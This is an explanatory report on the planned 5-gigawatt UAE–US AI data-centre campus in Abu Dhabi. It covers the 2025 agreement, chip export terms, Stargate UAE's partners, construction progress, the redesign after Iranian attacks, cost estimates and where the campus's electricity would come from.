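# The 5-Gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi

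## What was agreed, and who is building the campus

The UAE–US AI Campus is a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, planned to cover about 10 square miles and have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI group, leads the project. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with a combined capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete by December 2026. That is 4% of the planned capacity.

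### The bargain of May 2025

The project needed a deal between governments because AI data centres of this size run on advanced Nvidia chips, whose export the United States controls. American officials also distrusted G42 because of its past dealings with Chinese firms such as Huawei. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so selling to the company is close to selling to the state. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) recounts that G42 had already tried to reassure Washington by removing Huawei equipment, selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies and, in April 2024, taking a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft that came with a binding assurance agreement. The Biden administration still wanted to limit sales. Its AI diffusion rule would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards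 buy, at most, computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

On 15 May, during Trump's state visit, he and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the campus at a palace in Abu Dhabi. A photograph in the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* shows Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signing the agreement with Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the fullest official account, describes 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre that G42 would build and run with several US companies. The commercial pitch was that American cloud companies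 could use the campus to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Being closer saves only a little transmission time, though, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog noted in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, a post drawing on the Wall Street Journal.

The campus is part of a framework between the two governments, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* summarizes it in four short paragraphs. The US agreed to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, and both governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America. They also promised to set up a working group within 30 days. Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, more than nine months after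 that deadline, according to the State Department account reprinted in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership*.

The UAE's commitments are better documented than those of the US. *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet, states that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Taken literally, this would oblige the UAE to put money into another 5 gigawatts in the US once the Abu Dhabi campus is finished. But a minority stake might count as investing, and the fact sheet gives no timetable. Two months earlier, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. The White House presented the AI agreement as supporting that pledge but did not say how much of the money would go to data centres.

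The UAE's other published promise is to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to stop US technology from reaching third parties. Two weeks after the announcement, Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved Emirati organisations would work inside a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. As of October 2025, Chavez still judged the detailed conditions and their enforcement unresolved, and found no formal assurance agreement for Stargate UAE like the one covering Microsoft's work with G42. By the March 2026 meeting, both governments were describing G42's environment as operational and as a "gold-standard" framework.

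What the UAE gets is access to chips, and here the published record is thin. Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Commerce release contains a number of chips. Al Otaiba, in *US and UAE forge groundbreaking high-tech partnership based on AI*, wrote only of "a pathway" for the UAE to acquire advanced American semiconductors. The number that everyone quotes comes from anonymous sources: 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025 and perhaps continuing to 2030, with 100,000 of them going to G42. Malay Mail (2025) carried it on the day of the unveiling, attributing it to two people familiar with a preliminary agreement. Chavez assigns the other 400,000 a year to US firms building in the UAE, also on the strength of press reports. The State Department did later confirm the principle. At the March 2026 meeting the American side called its commitments "ironclad", continued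 access to US chips among them, on condition that the UAE could demonstrate its compliance with the security terms. It did not confirm the quantity. (The first export approval for G42, in November 2025, covered up to 35,000 chips.)

Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American Stargate data centres in return for Nvidia chips (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). China does not appear in the AI passages of the White House fact sheet, or anywhere in the Commerce release. The published texts include a promise to prevent the "diversion" of equipment, which would rule out many of the same dealings with China, but they do not include the broader duty to cut ties.

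The two governments also released slightly different accounts on the day. The Emirati state news agency's version, reproduced as the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), lacks Lutnick's sentence about "strong security guarantees" and the passage on stringent measures against diversion. Sheikh Tahnoun praises "today's agreement" in the American text and "today's unveiling" in the Emirati one. The significance of these differences is easy to overstate, since the ambassador was advertising the security terms within two weeks, but anyone who read only the Emirati text would have missed most of what Washington was asking for.

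### The companies in Stargate UAE

A week later, on 22 May 2025, six companies announced the campus's first project, Stargate UAE. It was the first Stargate project outside the United States, where OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank already ran a programme of data centres under that name. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described "dual investments": the cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati money for Stargate sites in the United States.

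The launch statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on the UAE president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae), describes how the partners divide the work. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, its newest at the time, and Cisco supplies networking and security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the statement doesn't specify its role.

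G42 builds through Khazna, its data-centre company, which already ran 30 data centres in the UAE when Data Center Dynamics published *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*. The American private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX hold minority stakes in Khazna. MGX is also an investor in the American Stargate, so it has invested in both sides of the "dual investments". G42 told reporters at the launch that it pays for the construction of the buildings.

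Lutnick promised that American companies would operate the data centres, but Chavez expects their role to be narrower than running the whole site. Under the arrangement Chavez expects, G42 would own and run the physical facilities, while OpenAI, Oracle and others would run the cloud services, software and AI models inside them. That would leave G42 in control of physical access, power and cooling. When Chavez wrote, the companies had not published details of who would be responsible for what.

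None of the launch documents states who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. But it also notes that the reported export terms would allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Ownership matters because chips that G42 owns would presumably count against its own reported quota of 100,000 a year, while chips that Oracle owns could come out of the much larger American share.

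### 200 megawatts, 1 gigawatt, 5 gigawatts

Stargate UAE accounts for 1 gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt campus, and the first 200 megawatts are part of that gigawatt. There is much less firm information about the rest of Stargate UAE than about those 200 megawatts, and less still about the rest of the campus.

| Capacity | Part of the project | Named user | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | First two buildings of Stargate UAE | OpenAI | 2026 | $7.6 billion, as Epoch AI estimates |
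| 1 gigawatt | All of Stargate UAE | OpenAI | Late 2028, on Khazna's target | $30 billion in The Straits Times; $37.9 billion as Epoch AI estimates |
| 5 gigawatts | The whole campus | None for the other 4 gigawatts in the May 2025 announcements | None in those announcements | None in those announcements |

The 2028 date comes from Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, who said in October 2025 that the company aimed to finish the cluster within three years (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is slightly earlier, January 2028. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, at the launch only the first 200 megawatts had a completion date, the companies had not finalised the remainder, and Emirati leaders were still looking for tenants for the rest of the campus.

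OpenAI and G42 disclosed no cost figures at the launch, and the available estimates differ a good deal. Chavez's estimate, about $14.4 billion, is less than half of either of the other two. Much of the gap probably comes from how each estimate accounts for the chips. Epoch AI's total is about $38 million per megawatt, far more than a building and its cooling normally cost, so it must include the computers.

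Sources use "first phase" in two senses. The Commerce Department and Reuters use it for the whole 1-gigawatt cluster. Al Naqbi used it for the first of that cluster's five phases, which is 200 megawatts, and the caption to Nagraj's article, which describes the first phase of the campus as complete, refers to the same 200 megawatts. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a different figure, with the first 500 megawatts coming online in 2026. The embassy does not explain this figure. Its own ambassador had written 200 megawatts in May 2025, and the companies' statements all give 200.

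The size of the site is uncertain too. Both governments' early material and Al Naqbi give 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025), a December 2025 report on a talk by Al Mubarak, gives 19.2 square kilometres (7.4 square miles), about nine times the size of Monaco. A unit conversion error does not explain the difference. The smaller figure may cover only the data-centre land, since Al Naqbi described his 10 square miles as holding "an entire AI ecosystem", with industry, research and logistics as well as computers. That is a guess, and neither G42 nor Khazna appears to have explained the difference. The area may matter less now, since Reuters has reported a plan to spread the later phases across the country.

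### Power and computing units

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. A building that draws 1 megawatt for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour of electricity. In the headline of Nagraj's article, the two buildings "generate" 200 megawatts, but data centres consume power.

IT power is the part of that electricity available to the computers, after subtracting cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a yardstick for newer ones.

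If the 100 megawatts listed for each of the two finished buildings are IT power, and the PUE is 1.3 (a value chosen for illustration), each building would draw 130 megawatts at full load and use 3,120 megawatt-hours a day. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s once they are full, or about 126,500 each. The Carnegie Endowment counts one GB200, which is closely related to the chips intended for Abu Dhabi, as about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, each building would need about 50,000 GB200s, for a total of about 100,000.

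Chavez gives around 100,000 chips for the 1-gigawatt cluster, which would mean 10 kilowatts per chip, five times what Epoch AI's estimate implies. A count of 100,000 chips fits the first 200 megawatts much better. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will have five times the power of the first two buildings but eight times the computing capacity, about 2 million H100-equivalents, presumably because later buildings would use newer chips.

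Announcements rarely specify what the campus's headline capacity measures. The Commerce Department wrote of "5GW of capacity for AI data centers", which could be IT power or total power. Epoch AI treats Stargate UAE's gigawatt as IT power, while the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog includes cooling and conversion losses in it. Khazna's practice elsewhere suggests IT power. The company specified 100 megawatts of IT capacity for its data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to Data Center Dynamics, and Epoch AI considers that data centre similar to the buildings in Abu Dhabi. If the campus's 5 gigawatts is all IT power, it would need 6.5 gigawatts of electricity at a PUE (total power divided by IT power) of 1.3. If 5 gigawatts is the total, about 3.8 gigawatts would reach the computers.

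## Construction so far, and the redesign after Iran's attacks

The only finished buildings on record at the campus are the two that house the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. They took about 18 months to build and were finished by the original deadline, the end of 2026, though an Emirati official had promised them for the third quarter. The later phases are much less certain, and since the spring of 2026 the UAE has reportedly been reconsidering where to put them.

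### From land clearing to two buildings

The U.S. Department of Commerce introduced the project on 15 May 2025 with the words "Breaking ground on 1GW AI Datacenter", but Epoch AI dates the first land clearing, for buildings 1 and 2, to 9 June.

G42 gave an update in October. The National reported that structural work was well advanced, Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times, and the first mechanical systems had reached the site. G42 promised to deliver the first 200 megawatts in 2026. On the same day, Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said that building the "first operational campus" would take another 18 to 24 months, which would put completion between April and October 2027. He may have been describing a larger part of the cluster than the first two buildings.

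Al Naqbi's three-year target for the full gigawatt was more an aim than a schedule. Maccioni reported for Reuters that week that discussions about the rest of the project were continuing. In *New update on Stargate UAE*, Varghese found no confirmed completion date for the gigawatt or the 5-gigawatt campus.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, gave the third-quarter target in December 2025. He told a conference that more than 5,000 workers were on site and that the steelwork already weighed one and a half times as much as the Eiffel Tower, as Kamel reported. By June 2026 the expected date had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna said it still planned to start running the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter, according to Al Bayan's *«بلومبرغ»: الإمارات تستثمر بقوة في مراكز البيانات*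 (2026), an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report. On 8 December Nagraj reported that the two buildings were complete.

So the buildings came at least two months later than Al Mubarak had said. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, is an obvious possible cause, but Khazna also had delays before it. Epoch AI found that a similar 100-megawatt building Khazna was constructing in the emirate of Ajman had slipped by more than a year, to December 2026, so it must have missed its first deadline before the war began.

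Given this record, the UAE Embassy's figure of 500 megawatts for 2026 is almost certainly wrong. Reaching it would take five buildings of the size Khazna is constructing in Abu Dhabi. In an image from November 2025, Epoch AI saw two and no clear sign of a third. A third building started the next day and built at the same pace as the first two would be ready around May 2027. Adding the Ajman building to the first two brings the 2026 total to only 300 megawatts. The embassy's page covers an export-control decision from July 2026, so it was updated in July 2026 or later, but the sentence about 500 megawatts may be older.

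### What a finished building still needs

Before a completed data centre can serve customers and earn money, the operator has to connect it to a high-voltage supply and test the cooling and backup power under load. Technicians then have to install and network the racks of chips and run test jobs to find faulty parts. Some of this work can overlap with construction, so the wait after completion may be short, but a building can stand empty for months if chips or electricity arrive late.

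The first 200 megawatts are documented only as far as the completion of the buildings. Nagraj's headline refers to "two completed buildings", and the caption to a photograph supplied by G42 describes the first phase as complete. The companies had promised more, since Khazna's September target was to have the capacity running. Epoch AI's last update before the announcement, on 23 November, still listed the site as under construction, with no computing capacity and no IT power in use.

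In its timeline entry for 1 December 2026, Epoch AI writes that both buildings "are operational", but this is a projection made before that date.

### How Epoch AI dates the full gigawatt

Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and public disclosures. The images show how many buildings a site has and how far along each one is. They can also show substations, generators and cooling equipment, which help estimate how much power a building can use. For the Abu Dhabi campus, Epoch AI lists the type of cooling as unknown, so its figure of 100 megawatts per building probably comes from the companies' announcements. It then estimates computing capacity from that figure and the chips likely to be available when each building opens.

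Epoch AI dated the first two buildings by comparing them with Khazna's building in Ajman. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected all three in December 2026. This was a good forecast of construction, since Khazna was also about to deliver the Ajman building when Nagraj reported the two Abu Dhabi buildings finished. But it is a weak test of the method, because in May 2025 the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog had already given the companies' target as the end of 2026.

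The date for the full gigawatt is more speculative. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Khazna starts eight more 100-megawatt buildings at once in December 2025, and each takes a year and a half, like the first two. The cluster would then reach 1 gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thinks Khazna is more likely to stagger the starts over several months, as happened at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, so its median estimate is January 2028.

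Epoch AI's latest image dates from 16 November 2025. Its optimistic case assumes that work on eight buildings began within weeks of that image, but there is no public evidence that it did. Even the January 2028 date requires the last of the eight to have started by about July 2026, while the whole project's design was under review. Epoch AI kept the estimate in its November 2026 update, but without a newer image.

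If Khazna instead starts the other eight buildings only now that the first two are finished, and begins all eight in December 2026, they would be ready in June 2028. Staggering them in the way Epoch AI allows for would move that to around the end of the year. To meet its own target of October 2028, Khazna would have to start the last building by April 2027. Building one 200-megawatt phase at a time, at the pace of the first, would take until December 2032. Late 2028 therefore looks more plausible than January for the buildings, but it still depends on Khazna working on most of them at once. A single new satellite image could make this estimate much earlier or later.

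### Cost per megawatt

The table below compares Epoch AI's cost estimates with the $30 billion given for the full gigawatt in a September Reuters report published by The Straits Times. The costs per H100-equivalent use Epoch AI's counts of about 253,000 for the first 200 megawatts and 2.02 million for the gigawatt. The last two rows apply the costs per megawatt to the whole campus.

| Capacity | Basis | Total cost | Cost per megawatt | Cost per H100-equivalent |
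|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | Epoch AI | $7.6 billion | $38 million | About $30,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | Epoch AI | $37.9 billion | $37.9 million | About $18,800 |
| 1 gigawatt | Reuters | $30 billion | $30 million | No chip count given |
| 5 gigawatts | Illustration at Epoch AI's rate | About $190 billion | $37.9 million | Not estimated |
| 5 gigawatts | Illustration at Reuters' rate | $150 billion | $30 million | Not estimated |

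The Reuters figure is about a fifth lower than Epoch AI's. Reuters does not break it down, but $30 million per megawatt is also too much for buildings alone, so it presumably includes chips. The difference could come from chip prices or from how many of the chips each total covers.

Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings cost about as much per megawatt as the rest but provide much less computing capacity per megawatt. The first 200 megawatts work out at about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the remaining 800 at about 2,210. A building that opens a year late therefore loses a year of use, but it can open with better chips for roughly the same money.

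The 5-gigawatt totals are only illustrations. They are calculated as if every later building will cost the same as the early ones, with no underground construction or air defences and no change in chip prices. They also count all 5 gigawatts as IT power. If 5 gigawatts is the total power instead, about 3.8 gigawatts would reach the computers at a PUE of 1.3, and the range would fall to $115–146 billion.

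Even the low end of the cost range is a lot of money for Abu Dhabi. In July 2026, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, one of the largest funds of its kind ever, according to Al Bayan. The whole campus would cost two to four times that, and MGX has many other investments to make. G42 and its partners do not appear to have announced financing for the 4 gigawatts beyond Stargate UAE.

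### The attacks and the reported redesign

After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Tehran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host US forces. In March 2026 these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target too. It included a map of the supposed site and the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Reuters wrote that the location had not been public knowledge, but commercial satellites can see buildings of this size, so secrecy could not have protected the site for long.

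Reuters reported no damage to the campus, and construction continued. State-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war and then carried on building, according to people cited in Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Khazna said in September that it had noticed no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, but it has an obvious interest in saying so and did not name the customers.

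Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the first attacks. On 11 September Reuters reported on that review, citing six anonymous people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said that the 5-gigawatt project would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. The authorities were considering putting some facilities underground. Those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Three sources said that the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling.

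Two of the people told Reuters that construction of the first phase would continue at its current site, with some modifications to protect it from air attack, while the rest of the project would probably go elsewhere. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) blurs this distinction by giving the dispersal plan a price that Reuters reports for Stargate UAE, the part that would stay.

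G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security and resilience standards for critical infrastructure. It did not deny the redesign, and its reply is consistent with work continuing as planned on the first gigawatt while the government redesigns the other four. OpenAI reported "good progress" and did not address the redesign. The Emirati advanced technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment.

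The review itself is fairly well sourced, but its outcome is less so. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final masterplan, or how the changes would affect the budget and schedule. No revised masterplan appears to have come out since, and the December announcement concerned only the first two buildings.

### What dispersal would gain and cost

A 5-gigawatt campus would have 50 buildings of 100 megawatts each, and a missile that destroyed one would remove 2% of the capacity. The greater danger on a single site is damage to equipment that many buildings share, such as a large substation, a transmission line or the main fibre connections. Separate sites would limit how much Iran could disable with one strike. If the UAE divided the later 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites, for instance, losing one would remove 500 megawatts. New sites could also be farther from Al Dhafra,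 which is a target with or without a data centre next to it.

Iran's attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE even though they were separate facilities, so spreading capacity across sites does not guarantee that it will survive. Customers keep their service only if the surviving sites have enough spare capacity to take over the work, which means leaving very expensive AI chips idle. Dispersed sites are also harder to defend, because one set of interceptors can cover a compact campus, but a dispersed network needs several sets or has to leave some sites with less protection.

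A data centre built underground would still be vulnerable to attack. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 100-megawatt facility inside a mountain must get rid of at least 100 megawatts of heat. The equipment that releases this heat into the air has to be at the surface or connected to it, as do the power lines. An attacker could shut down the computers by hitting the cooling equipment or the power lines. This is probably why the reported changes include extra power and cooling as well as thicker concrete. Ras Al Khaimah is also closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, which would leave less time to intercept a missile.

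Splitting the campus would cost more mainly because each site would need its own grid connection, cooling, security, maintenance staff and spare equipment. In a simplified case where every site keeps one spare 100-megawatt block of backup power, a single 4-gigawatt campus would need 41 blocks and eight 500-megawatt sites would need 48, or 17% more. American and Emirati officials would also have more places to inspect for diverted chips.

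The redesign could speed up construction or slow it down. Khazna already runs data centres around the country and can reuse its designs, and work at several sites could happen at the same time. But each new site needs land, permits and a power connection before construction starts, and the year-long delay in Ajman shows that even a single building away from the main campus can be late. Excavation would presumably take longer than building on flat desert.

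Spreading the campus across several sites in the UAE would make almost no difference to how quickly it answers users' requests, but it would make training large models harder. A signal takes about 1 millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, compared with about 16 milliseconds to reach a user 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) away, at the edge of the area the campus was meant to serve. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and slow or congested links leave them idle. Companies can train across several sites if they pay for very high-capacity fibre, but an attacker could cut those links. A dispersed campus would therefore suit a regional cloud service better than a customer that wanted several gigawatts for a single training run.

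## Where the electricity would come from

At full size, the campus would need roughly a quarter to a third as much electricity as the whole UAE uses today. The two governments promised a mix of nuclear, solar and natural gas. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* lists the same three sources. Abu Dhabi is building enough new generating capacity to cover the first gigawatt. The other four would probably rely mostly on gas plants that the emirate also needs for its other customers.

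### How much the campus would use

A constant load of 200 megawatts uses about 1.75 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is 1 million megawatt-hours). A load of 1 gigawatt uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, and 5 gigawatts uses 43.8. *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the country's total demand in 2025 at 173 terawatt-hours, so the full campus would add about 25%. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) also gives a quarter.

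That calculation treats 5 gigawatts as the campus's total power. If it is only the IT power, the total is higher, at 5 gigawatts multiplied by the PUE. *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release published by IT Business Net, gives a design PUE of 1.18 for modern data centres in the UAE. The table shows annual electricity use in terawatt-hours at PUEs of 1.18 and 1.3.

| Capacity | If total power | If IT power, PUE 1.18 | If IT power, PUE 1.3 | If IT power, PUE 1.3, at 70% load |
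|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 1.75 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 gigawatt | 8.8 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 gigawatts | 43.8 | 51.7 | 56.9 | 39.9 |
| 5 gigawatts, as a share of 2025 demand | 25% | 30% | 33% | 23% |

The real saving at 70% load would be a little smaller than this, because some cooling and electrical losses continue when the computers are less busy.

Wood Mackenzie expects the UAE's data centres to use just over 6 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 3 in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use more than that if it were complete and running at 70% load. At a PUE of 1.3, the forecast growth of about 3 terawatt-hours is enough for 260 megawatts of new IT capacity at full load, or about 375 megawatts at 70% load. Even if the campus used all of that growth, it would cover only 5–8% of the planned 5 gigawatts. But Khazna's building in Ajman also needs some of it, as does a separate 200-megawatt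 expansion for Microsoft that the lawyers Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*.

The forecasters probably did not expect the campus to fail. IT Business Net's press release attributes the low number to a model that covers only rented data-centre space, though Wood Mackenzie's summary does not mention such a limit. The forecasters knew about the project, since Groues and McCarthy cite both Stargate UAE and the 5-gigawatt ambition in *Digital load, clean grid*. But they describe Stargate UAE as a $1.5 billion joint venture between Microsoft and G42, apparently confusing it with Microsoft's earlier investment in G42, which suggests that they had not modelled it in detail. Wood Mackenzie's national forecast is also low. It has total demand rising by 52 terawatt-hours by 2040, and the full campus would use most or all of that increase,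 leaving little for population growth, industry or electric cars.

Abu Dhabi also has to supply the campus on the hottest summer days, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak. EWEC, the state company that plans and buys the emirate's power, expected peak demand on its system to rise from 16.4 gigawatts in 2022 to 24.3 in 2030. This appears to be its latest detailed peak forecast, and MEES, an energy newsletter, reported it in July 2023, almost two years before the campus was announced. The campus could add another 5 to 6.5 gigawatts. The National's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026) gives the emirate's installed capacity as 25 gigawatts, with 50 projected by 2050. Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025) reports that in May 2025, less than two weeks after the campus was unveiled, the UAE's energy minister,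 Suhail al-Mazrouei, called the growth in demand "overwhelming", even for a country like the UAE.

### Nuclear power from Barakah

In the United States, a large cloud company can sign a long-term contract with the developer of a new solar or wind farm, who then uses the contract to finance construction. Wood Mackenzie notes that UAE regulations do not allow this. A data centre can have its own generation only if the plant is on site or directly connected. Otherwise it buys from the grid, and in Abu Dhabi EWEC procures all the grid's power. This makes it hard to say which plant supplies the campus.

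The UAE has one nuclear plant, Barakah, whose four reactors have a combined capacity of 5.6 gigawatts. Hundt and colleagues estimate that it produces around 40 terawatt-hours a year. By their figures, it supplied about 25% of the country's electricity when the last reactor opened and perhaps 20% in 2024, because demand had grown. The full campus would use more than Barakah's output, which already goes to other customers.

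No new reactor appears to have been announced for the campus. Barakah's first reactor took about eight years to build, so one ordered today would probably be finished long after the 2028 target for Stargate UAE.

The campus could more easily get a contractual share of the existing output. Abu Dhabi issues certificates for each unit of nuclear and renewable electricity, and a customer that buys them can claim to use low-carbon power. Hundt and colleagues point out that the certificates give the customer no right to buy electricity directly from a generator. At full load and a PUE of 1.3, Stargate UAE could cover its electricity use with about 28% of Barakah's certificates. But Barakah would produce no more electricity, and other customers could no longer claim that share. Gas plants would still have to supply most of the extra demand.

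### Round-the-clock solar

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable-energy company, is building a plant with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. It covers 90 square kilometres and costs $6 billion, according to MEED's *Unlocking AI's carbon conundrum* (2025). MEES reported that Masdar broke ground in October 2025. Masdar completed the financing in June 2026 and expects the plant to start operating in 2027.

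Around midday the panels can produce up to 5.2 gigawatts. Of that, 1 gigawatt goes to the grid and the other 4.2 can fill the batteries in about four and a half hours. The batteries can then supply 1 gigawatt for up to 19 hours, minus some losses, which is a few hours longer than a winter night. Supplying 1 gigawatt for a full day takes 24 gigawatt-hours, equal to about 4.6 hours of the panels' full output, plus enough to cover the battery losses. That is realistic for Abu Dhabi most of the time, but a run of dusty or cloudy days could drain the batteries, so the grid still needs backup.

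Five such plants would supply 5 gigawatts. They would need 26 gigawatts of panels, 95 gigawatt-hours of batteries and 450 square kilometres of land, and would cost $30 billion at the first plant's price. If the 5 gigawatts is IT power and the PUE is 1.3, the campus would need six and a half plants. Abu Dhabi has enough desert, but building that much would take a long time. At the end of 2024 the whole UAE had 6.8 gigawatts of renewable capacity, and its target for 2030 was 19.8 gigawatts, according to The National's *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (2025). EWEC plans to buy 1.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity a year for its general supply. At that pace, installing the panels for four more round-the-clock plants would take about 14 years.

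Cost is less of an obstacle than it looks. In pv magazine's *UAE's massive solar-plus-storage project set to redefine baseload power, says Wood Mackenzie* (2026), Michelle Davis, Wood Mackenzie's head of solar, says Masdar's project costs about six times as much as a new combined-cycle gas plant, too much for most countries to copy it. That is presumably the construction cost, which leaves out the decades of fuel a gas plant needs. MEED puts the price of the solar plant's electricity at about $60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the 11.4 terawatt-hours Stargate UAE would use each year would cost about $680 million, less than 2% of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building and equipping the cluster. Its owners could afford to pay a good deal more for clean power if the rules allowed them to finance it.

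The first plant is not reserved for the campus. The UAE's president announced the plant in January 2025, four months before the campus was announced, and said it would help power advances in AI. EWEC and the Abu Dhabi utility TAQA later said it would supply AI data centres, but did not name any.

### Gas plants

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot, expanding gases to spin a generator. An open-cycle plant releases the exhaust and turns roughly 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which raises the efficiency to well over 50%. Open-cycle plants are quicker to build, and they start and stop faster, so grid operators normally use them for peaks in demand and backup. They are a poor choice for a data centre that runs constantly, unless building quickly matters more than saving fuel.

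Speed did matter for Al Dhafra, a 1-gigawatt open-cycle gas plant. TAQA signed a 24-year contract in April 2025 to sell the plant's output to EWEC, and secured financing in December. The plant is due to start operating by May 2027, according to Enerdata's *Ansaldo Energia will provide gas turbines for a 1 GW project*. It is part of a programme by EWEC, TAQA and Masdar worth about 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion), which also includes the round-the-clock solar plant. A quarter of the money is for the grid, according to NS Energy.

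| Plant | Type | Capacity | Due | Stated link to AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah | Nuclear | 5.6 gigawatts | Operating | None for this campus beyond the promised energy mix |
| Round-the-clock solar | Solar and batteries | 1 gigawatt, constant | 2027 | AI data centres in general |
| Al Dhafra | Open-cycle gas | 1 gigawatt | May 2027 | Data-centre projects in general |
| Taweelah C | Combined-cycle gas | 2.6 gigawatts | 2029 | None in the contract announcement, as MEES reports it |
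| Al Nouf | Combined-cycle gas | Up to 3.3 gigawatts | No date given | National AI strategy, according to MEED's industry sources |

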